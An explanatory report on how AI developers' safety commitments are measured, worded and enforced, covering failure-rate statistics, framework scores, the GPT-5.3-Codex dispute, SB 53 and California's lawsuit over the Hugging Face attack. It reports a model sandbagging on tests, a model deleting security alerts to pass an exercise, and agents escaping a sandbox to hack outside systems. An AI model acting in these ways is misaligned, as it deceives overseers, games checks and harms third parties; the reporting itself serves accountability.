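All these figures assume independent trials. A tester who writes 300 questions and rewords each one 100 times has 30,000 prompts, but they provide much less information than 30,000 independent ones, because an assistant that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too. A standard formula from survey sampling corrects for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions of each question and r is the correlation between their results. If r is only 0.1, the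 30,000 prompts are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones. A test with no failures would then support a promised failure rate of roughly 1 in 900.

### Why test questions may not resemble real use

Test writers often choose hard cases on purpose. OpenAI built one set of safety tests for GPT-5.3-Codex around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates don't represent average use. It had introduced these tests because models did so well on the older ones that the scores were no longer very informative.

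The mix of easy and hard questions can greatly change a failure rate. Suppose the bank's assistant gets 2% of hard questions wrong and 0.01% of easy ones. If half the test questions are hard, it fails about 1% of the test. If only 1% of customers' questions are hard, it fails about 0.03% of the time in use, roughly 34 times less often. A deployer that wanted a flattering result could fill its test with easy questions.

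Taking a random sample of real questions avoids most of this, so the bank's wording uses one. But the bank can't do that before launch, and outsiders can't do it without access to private conversations. Outsiders can still write their own questions, as long as they report the failure rate for each type separately. If the bank then publishes how often customers ask each type, anyone can calculate the overall rate.

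No such mix exists for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for whatever works, so the 3/n rule doesn't help. OpenAI noticed that more skilled red-teaming groups took less time to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. Finding none may therefore only show that the testers weren't very good.

A model may also behave differently during a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, told OpenAI that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

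### How specific companies' frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention at all, to 100%, for meeting the highest possible standard. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

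Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the companies could do much better by copying each other.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. A company could also score well by describing a bad test thoroughly. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, had helped write the framework of G42, which placed third. The ranking isn't much use to the bank because the criteria are about managing catastrophes, so Cohere came last even though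 its list of everyday risks would suit the bank best.

None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for setting a numerical limit on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Eight scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and many relied on terms such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

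Nine companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. So readers can often find out who decides, but not which test result would stop development or release.

Many promises about what happens next are also optional. Most of the frameworks qualify their plans for pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Google DeepMind lists safeguards that it "may include" once a model crosses a misuse threshold, and xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues accept that such flexibility may be practical while nobody knows which safeguards work. But a company that says it may do something keeps its word even if it never does it. It could stay flexible and still give outsiders something to check by promising either to pause or to publish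 its reasons for continuing.

A company can still drop a firmly worded commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready. But because the promise had been clear, outsiders could see the change.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI and one of its critics disagreed about whether a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework was compulsory. The framework has a table of dangerous capabilities, the harm OpenAI fears from each and the safeguards it will apply. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One safeguard entry for that level begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" (the model acting against its developer's intentions). The entry applies them to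 "large-scale internal deployment" (large-scale use inside OpenAI) and sets no other condition.

The neighbouring column, which describes the harm, does mention another possible condition, long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote there that a model able to get round its technical restrictions could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks "in conjunction with" this autonomy. It wasn't clear whether autonomy was a condition for the safeguards or just part of OpenAI's reason for wanting them. When the framework came out, Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, read the table as requiring misalignment safeguards for High cyber models in large-scale internal use, but added "probably".

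On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the system card that it was activating the safeguards for that level.

Much further down, OpenAI added a note saying it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Readers might think that every internal deployment of a High cyber model required misalignment safeguards, however autonomous the model was. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and would clarify this in future versions. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was that autonomous, but admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and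 had relied on substitutes.

OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. OpenAI uses these reports to assess whether its safeguards are sufficient.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking California's Senate Bill 53, which forbids developers from breaching their own frameworks or making misleading statements about compliance. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the group said that OpenAI had crossed its own threshold but didn't appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment. Gallagher, who writes for the group, later described the episode under the heading "Evading the rules". OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but again conceded that the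 wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the system card.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The safeguards entry uses the word "require" and doesn't mention autonomy. An appendix does let OpenAI argue that a model is safe because it can't act autonomously, but this is one of five arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has met the safeguard standard. The suggested evidence for it is a test of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI didn't have a robust one. In OpenAI's favour, the column heading calls the entries "guidelines", and it makes some sense to read a safeguard in light of the harm it is meant to prevent.

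OpenAI also treated uncertainty in two different ways. It assumed that the model had reached a dangerous level of cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but when it couldn't robustly measure autonomy, it relied on the lack of evidence and assumed that the model hadn't reached a dangerous level. The framework didn't say which rule to apply to autonomy.

OpenAI could have prevented most of this with another sentence or two in 2025. It could have defined "large-scale" as a number of employees or a number of tasks a day. It could also have named a test of autonomy, set the score that would exempt a model, and said that a model without a valid score counts as autonomous. Instead, it explained its meaning only on the day it released the model, when the stricter reading would have been most inconvenient.

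On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. OpenAI identifies this document as its framework under the California law. It omits the disputed requirement, but it commits OpenAI to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, so anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to a promise must now also work out which document contains it. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard.

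### The cost of being exact

A deployer can also keep an exact promise while neglecting whatever the promise leaves out. The bank could meet its limit by having the assistant answer every question about fees with a link to the price list. The assistant would make no errors and refuse no questions, but customers would be no better informed. The bank could also spend its whole testing budget on fees and ignore wrong answers about fraud, which might cost customers far more.

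A score can be misleading even when nobody at the company is cheating. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to reach a target without setting off too many security alerts. It set off too many, but then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and reached the target. A real hacker might do the same, but OpenAI had designed the exercise to measure a different skill. Someone who saw only this result would have recorded a pass, but the model failed the exercise after OpenAI closed the loophole.

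Exact tests also go out of date. OpenAI used to check safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model, but it called that approach flawed and abandoned it in the 2025 version of its framework. It has also stopped reporting the easier hacking challenges it once used. If OpenAI had promised to keep using those tests, it would have had to either break the promise or rely on bad evidence.

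These are good reasons to let the test change, but they don't justify a vague limit. Like China's providers, the bank can replace its questions but keep its definition of a failure, its limit and its refunds fixed. If it must change the method, it can run the old and new tests on the same version of the assistant and publish both results, so that customers can see whether the new test is easier. An outside tester can keep some questions secret to make it harder to train the assistant for the test. A fixed point of comparison, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological weapons, also stops a threshold from rising merely because other AI models have improved.

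A numerical limit can also be exact but easy to meet, as xAI's limit on dishonesty shows. For catastrophic misuse, there may be no failure rate that anyone can honestly promise. A developer can still specify which tests it will run, who will see the results, what it will do if it can't rule out a dangerous capability, and by what date. Outsiders could then check whether it had done those things, although they still wouldn't know how likely a catastrophe was.

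## How publishing a standard makes a deployer answerable

A checkable commitment makes a deployer answerable only if the deployer publishes its standard, someone compares that standard with what the deployer does, and someone with power over the deployer responds to any shortfall. That power may belong to a regulator, a judge, or a large customer who can cancel a contract.

By 10 February 2026, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune was reporting the Midas Project's accusation against the company. The watchdog group could support its accusation by comparing documents that OpenAI had published. But it had no power to fine OpenAI, so any penalty was up to California's attorney general.

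A deployer may publish nothing, or publish a promise too vague to break. Even a clear promise may go unread. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that an American who read the privacy policy of every website they visited would spend about 200 hours a year on it. Watchdogs and journalists can do some of this reading for the public, but they mostly watch famous companies, and no one is likely to investigate a dental practice's booking chatbot.

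Even a determined reader may miss a breach because the evidence is inside the company. If someone does find one, the regulator may lack the staff or legal power to act, or the penalty may be less than the company saved by the breach.

These chances multiply. Suppose that when the bank with the customer-service assistant breaks its promise, there is a 50% chance that anyone compares promise and conduct, a 40% chance that the comparison reveals the breach, and a 50% chance that someone with power then acts. The chance that the bank pays for its breach is:

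0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

A purely self-interested bank that could save £100,000 by skipping its tests will skip them unless the penalty and lost business would exceed £1 million. Doubling any one of the three chances would halve that figure.

### When silence counts as bad news

Customers may be able to punish a deployer without a regulator's help. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, separately showed why sellers might reveal their products' quality even if no law required it.

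Suppose hospitals are buying drug-dosing assistants whose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A hospital will pay £1,000 for each point it expects, and every seller can prove its score at no cost. If all the sellers stay silent, hospitals expect the average score and pay for 50 points. Sellers with scores above 50 would then earn more by proving them. Once they do, hospitals realise that the silent sellers must score between 0 and 50, and pay them for only 25 points. Now the sellers above 25 have a reason to disclose their scores, and so on down the scale. In the end only a seller with a score of zero has nothing to gain from disclosure, so hospitals can assume that a silent seller scored zero.

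However, the argument assumes that sellers can prove their safety scores. If a seller with a score of 5 can claim 95 and nobody can tell, hospitals will ignore every claim and pay every seller as if it had scored 50. The safest seller then earns nothing extra for being safe. An outside audit could make the claims believable.

Proof also costs money. Let k be the cost of proving a score, measured in the same points, and let x be the score below which sellers stay silent. Silent sellers have an average score of x/2, and a seller exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

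x − k = x/2, so x = 2k

If proof costs 10 points, the bottom fifth of sellers stay silent, and if it costs 50, all of them do. A small deployer that can't afford hundreds of hours of testing may stay silent more because of its budget than because its system is unsafe.

The argument is weakest when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Let a be the fraction of a product's safety that buyers will pay for because it protects them. The condition becomes:

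ax − k = ax/2, so x = 2k/a

If proof still costs 10 points but buyers value only a fifth of the safety, x is 100 and nobody discloses anything. This is a serious problem for frontier safety frameworks, which mainly concern attacks on people other than the buyer. Someone choosing a chatbot to plan dinners has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a terrorist, although they may well want every company to meet that standard.

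Real buyers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) examined sales of salad dressings. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, all the low-fat dressings carried them but most of the fattier ones didn't. The fattiest dressings lost sales once they had labels, which shouldn't have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. In the laboratory games reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players who received no information guessed that the hidden number was better than it usually was. Their guesses improved when they got feedback after each round, but a hospital that buys one dosing assistant every five years gets very little feedback.

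### Broken promises as deception

A government can punish a false safety claim without passing a law about AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and it presumes that explicit claims matter to customers.

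The FTC built much of American privacy enforcement on this rule. The country had no general law on how websites should handle personal data, but many sites published privacy policies, and the FTC treated breaking one as deception. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted people's home pages, of passing on members' personal information after telling them it wouldn't do so without permission. GeoCities settled without admitting wrongdoing.

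A company often pays little for its first deceptive statement, because the FTC usually can't fine it and the Supreme Court in 2021 removed the agency's main way of getting money back for customers through the courts. But a settlement with the FTC normally comes with an order, and the agency can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken the order.

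In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue that companies and their lawyers treat the FTC's privacy settlements much like legal precedents. But nearly all the companies it pursued settled, so judges have tested few of the FTC's legal theories.

The same approach works for AI products sold with a stated performance figure. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, a small company, of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. The process worked because the company stated a figure, someone tested it, and a regulator acted on the difference.

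The bank's case would be more complicated. (In the United States, the FTC has no authority over banks, but other regulators enforce similar rules.) If the assistant gives too many wrong answers in one quarter, and the bank publishes the result, switches off the answers and refunds its customers, it has done what it said it would. It is in much more trouble if it keeps advertising quarterly tests after it has stopped running them. A deployer that spells out what it will do after a failure therefore gives itself some protection and its customers a remedy.

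Deception law applies less easily to promises about catastrophic misuse. A company could argue that ordinary customers never considered its bioweapons threshold, so a false statement about it didn't affect their choices.

### Negligence and common practice

Someone injured by an AI system can sue for negligence even if they never bought anything from the deployer. They must show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Courts often consider what other businesses in the same trade do, so published standards can matter even to companies that haven't published their own.

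*Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a New York case, concerned a tenant badly cut by a shower door made of ordinary glass. He had evidence that landlords had commonly used shatterproof glass for years. The state's highest court held that a jury could treat this common practice as evidence of what reasonable care required. By the same logic, if most hospitals announced that a pharmacist checks every dose their AI assistant recommends, a hospital without such a check would have to explain why it had none.

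A common practice can also be too lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their coal barges in a storm after their crews, who had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners fitted radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held these owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Similarly, a poor AI safeguard doesn't become reasonable just because every AI company uses it.

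A deployer's own standard is less straightforward as evidence. American courts often let a jury hear that a company broke its own rules, but many refuse to treat the breach as negligence in itself. Otherwise, a hospital that required two checks when one was enough would be worse off in court than a hospital that required only one.

A Canadian case suggests how this could work for a business that merely offers a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, though another page on the airline's website correctly said he couldn't. A British Columbia tribunal needed neither an AI law nor a published error rate to find that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

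Passengers like him are unusual because their loss is clear and its cause is obvious. In negligence cases, courts are often reluctant to compensate people for purely financial losses unless the two sides have a special relationship. If a criminal uses a model's advice in an attack, the victim would have to prove that the advice made a difference, which could be very hard.

### California's suit against OpenAI

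California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, in the largest test so far of an AI company's public assurances. The case centres on July's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into the platform. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

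In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about these tests. It alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure "sandboxes" (computing environments cut off from the outside world), but removed or left out safeguards that it builds into its public models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

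Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. An internal policy can't have misled outsiders who never read it. But if the state can show that staff knew they were breaking the company's rules, OpenAI will have a harder time arguing that its public assurances were an honest mistake.

These allegations support a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The wording of OpenAI's assurances will probably matter a lot. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, its monitoring records could prove the promise false. It can more easily defend the word "robust" as a matter of opinion.

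The state's other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, from IBTimes UK, reports the state's argument that unsafe testing isn't useful enough to society to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and anyone who goes online. This claim could apply to a company that had published nothing, because it doesn't depend on a broken promise. Judges have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim over the marketing of opioids.

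The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction doesn't mention Senate Bill 53, the state's AI safety law. The state could still rely on SB 53, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another law to prove that a business practice was "unlawful", but it can win on deception or nuisance without doing so.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its corporate arm, OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson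 for its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation.

The figure of 80 is part of the dispute. The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

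OpenAI rejects much of this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. OpenAI also denied stonewalling, saying it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The state disagrees, and points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

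If other laboratories have the same problem, OpenAI might find it easier to argue that it took ordinary care, but that wouldn't make a false assurance true.

All the allegations remain untested, and the lawsuit has barely begun. IBTimes UK noted after the filing that no court had ruled on either claim. Bonta announced his investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The latest development is only a 22 November newsletter in which he repeated that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

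The case could matter even if the penalties are small. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and that the exchange of evidence before trial might produce a fuller account of what happened. Such an account would help outsiders compare OpenAI's assurances with its conduct, which they couldn't do while the tests were private. Myrow cautions that a settlement before trial could keep much of the evidence from the public.

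Private groups can use the same law, but unlike the attorney general, they have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm from AI systems that they can't control.

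### Does liability reward vague promises?

Given these cases, a cautious lawyer might advise a deployer to promise as little as possible. Workado got into trouble partly because it had advertised a figure. If it had called its detector "highly accurate", the FTC would have had a harder case. Under a 2005 European Union directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader that breaks a code of conduct it claims to follow can be guilty of misleading consumers, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational.

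The history of privacy policies gives this objection some support. When the FTC surveyed American commercial websites in 1998, only 14% disclosed anything about how they used personal information. By 2000, 88% of a random sample did. The FTC had begun suing companies over broken privacy promises in the meantime, so the threat of liability didn't stop most websites from publishing disclosures. However, the FTC was also warning that Congress might have to legislate, which gave companies another reason to publish something.

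Only about a fifth of the websites in the 2000 sample published policies that covered, even partly, all four practices the FTC considered basic: notice, choice, access and security. Policies later became harder to read. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos et al., 2021) analysed about a million policies from two decades and found that they had doubled in length and seldom disclosed common tracking technologies.

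If deployers would rather publish nothing, a government can make publication compulsory. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect its residents' personal information to post a privacy policy and comply with it. SB 53 imposes a similar duty on large frontier developers. A deployer that publishes nothing can still be sued for negligence or nuisance, because neither claim requires a broken promise. In 2015 a federal appeals court also let the FTC treat a hotel group's poor data security as an unfair practice, which is a separate violation from deception.

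Compulsory disclosures can still be vague, but a standard form can help. In 2009, eight US agencies issued a model privacy notice for financial companies. Its table lists reasons for sharing customers' data, and for each one the company must say whether it shares the data and whether customers can limit the sharing. The form was optional, but many companies used it, so Cranor, Leon and Ur (2016) could use software to compare 6,191 companies' notices in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices*. They found large differences between similar companies, contradictory statements, and some companies that didn't offer customers a choice the law required.

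AI deployers could report their failure rate, sample size and remedy on a similar form, which would have no place for general statements such as "we take accuracy seriously". Someone would still need to check the answers. Cranor and her colleagues could tell from a notice that a bank claimed not to share its customers' data, but not whether the claim was true.

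## Laws that hold a company to its own standard

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and it lets the state seek a fine from a developer that breaks its own framework without proving that the developer misled anyone. The state chooses the subjects that the framework must cover, and the company decides how strict to be.

This is close to the scheme Braithwaite proposed in 1982, except that no agency has to approve the company's rules. The state can act against a company that leaves out a required subject, but not against one that covers every required subject and promises very little.

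Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on developers, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point.

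### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly answers Ball's complaint that compute thresholds overlook reasoning models. Only "large" developers have to write a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

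The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a drug-dosing assistant that killed 60 patients in separate incidents at 60 hospitals.

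A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, reviewing those safeguards before release, using outside assessors, responding to incidents, and managing the risks of models used inside the company. The law sets no threshold of its own. It also doesn't clearly require outside assessors, because a developer that said it rarely used them would still have described its approach.

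The company must then follow its own framework. If the framework commits it to testing every model for a certain capability, skipping the test is a violation. Anything the framework says the company "may" do remains optional.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. When it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law doesn't forbid changes that weaken the framework, and it doesn't require advance notice like the 60 days' warning that the bank with the customer-service assistant promised its customers. A developer could apparently relax a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public about the change four weeks later.

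When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. For models used only inside the company, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential.

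SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exemption from the duty to comply. That difference could matter in a case like the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, in which OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous. Fortune reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". An honest and reasonable misreading might excuse a company's public statements about its compliance, but not necessarily its failure to include a safeguard.

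Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymized annual summary. Employees who manage these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate.

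Civil penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Members of the public can't sue over a breach, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), though whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

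Legislators considered a tougher draft that would have required annual outside audits of compliance from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The final amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internally used models confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

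### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the New York, California and Illinois laws have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement, but Illinois also requires audits. New York is somewhat stricter on reporting and repeat offences, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

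The bill that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own rules allowed it. That ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks and cites further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

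The European Union's equivalent is the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Following the Code is one way for a developer to show that it has done so.

A signatory must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines its own risk tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and its own criteria for accepting a risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory must justify its choices, leave a safety margin and hold back a model that fails its criteria.

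Signatories to the Code also promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice (METR, 2025). This gives the European Commission grounds to criticise a framework that falls behind those of other companies. California's law only requires a developer to describe how it takes outside standards into account.

Signatories still have a lot of discretion. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which is also its public summary under the Code, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". The framework describes tiers of dangerous capability but doesn't specify the tier, or the probability of harm, at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The fuller version that signatories give the Commission may be more specific, but customers can't use it to check OpenAI's commitment.

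| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Optional, but the AI Act's duties are compulsory |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, for at least four named dangers |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
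| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

### Duties for ordinary deployers

None of these laws requires the bank to publish anything about its assistant. MultiState (2025) noted that SB 53 was unusual because it regulated the developers of AI models instead of the businesses that use them to deal with customers.

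In its 2024 AI Act, which Latham & Watkins contrasts with SB 53, Colorado tried to regulate both the development and the use of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A deployer would have had to write and follow a risk-management policy, assess each system's effects and publish a statement of how it managed the risk of discrimination. These requirements were much closer to a self-declared commitment for ordinary businesses, although an assistant that only answers questions about fees probably wouldn't have counted as high-risk.

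Those duties never took effect. Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that doesn't require a risk-management policy. Since 2023, a separate Colorado regulation has required life insurers that use algorithms and outside consumer data to write and follow such a policy, and the state extended the regulation to health and car insurers in 2025. The insurers report to the state's insurance regulator but don't have to publish their policies, so customers can't hold them to what they wrote.

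The EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies and companies that assess people's credit, to analyse how a system is likely to affect people's rights before they first use it. They must also plan what to do if harm occurs and report the results of the analysis to a regulator. The EU has postponed these duties, so they don't apply yet.

### The missing risk tiers

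In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, covered four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for every category.

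OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published safety reports on all three, but none of the reports gave a tier in any category. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project objected that this framework has no category for loss of control.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. No official response to the allegation is publicly known, and the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI is based on other laws.

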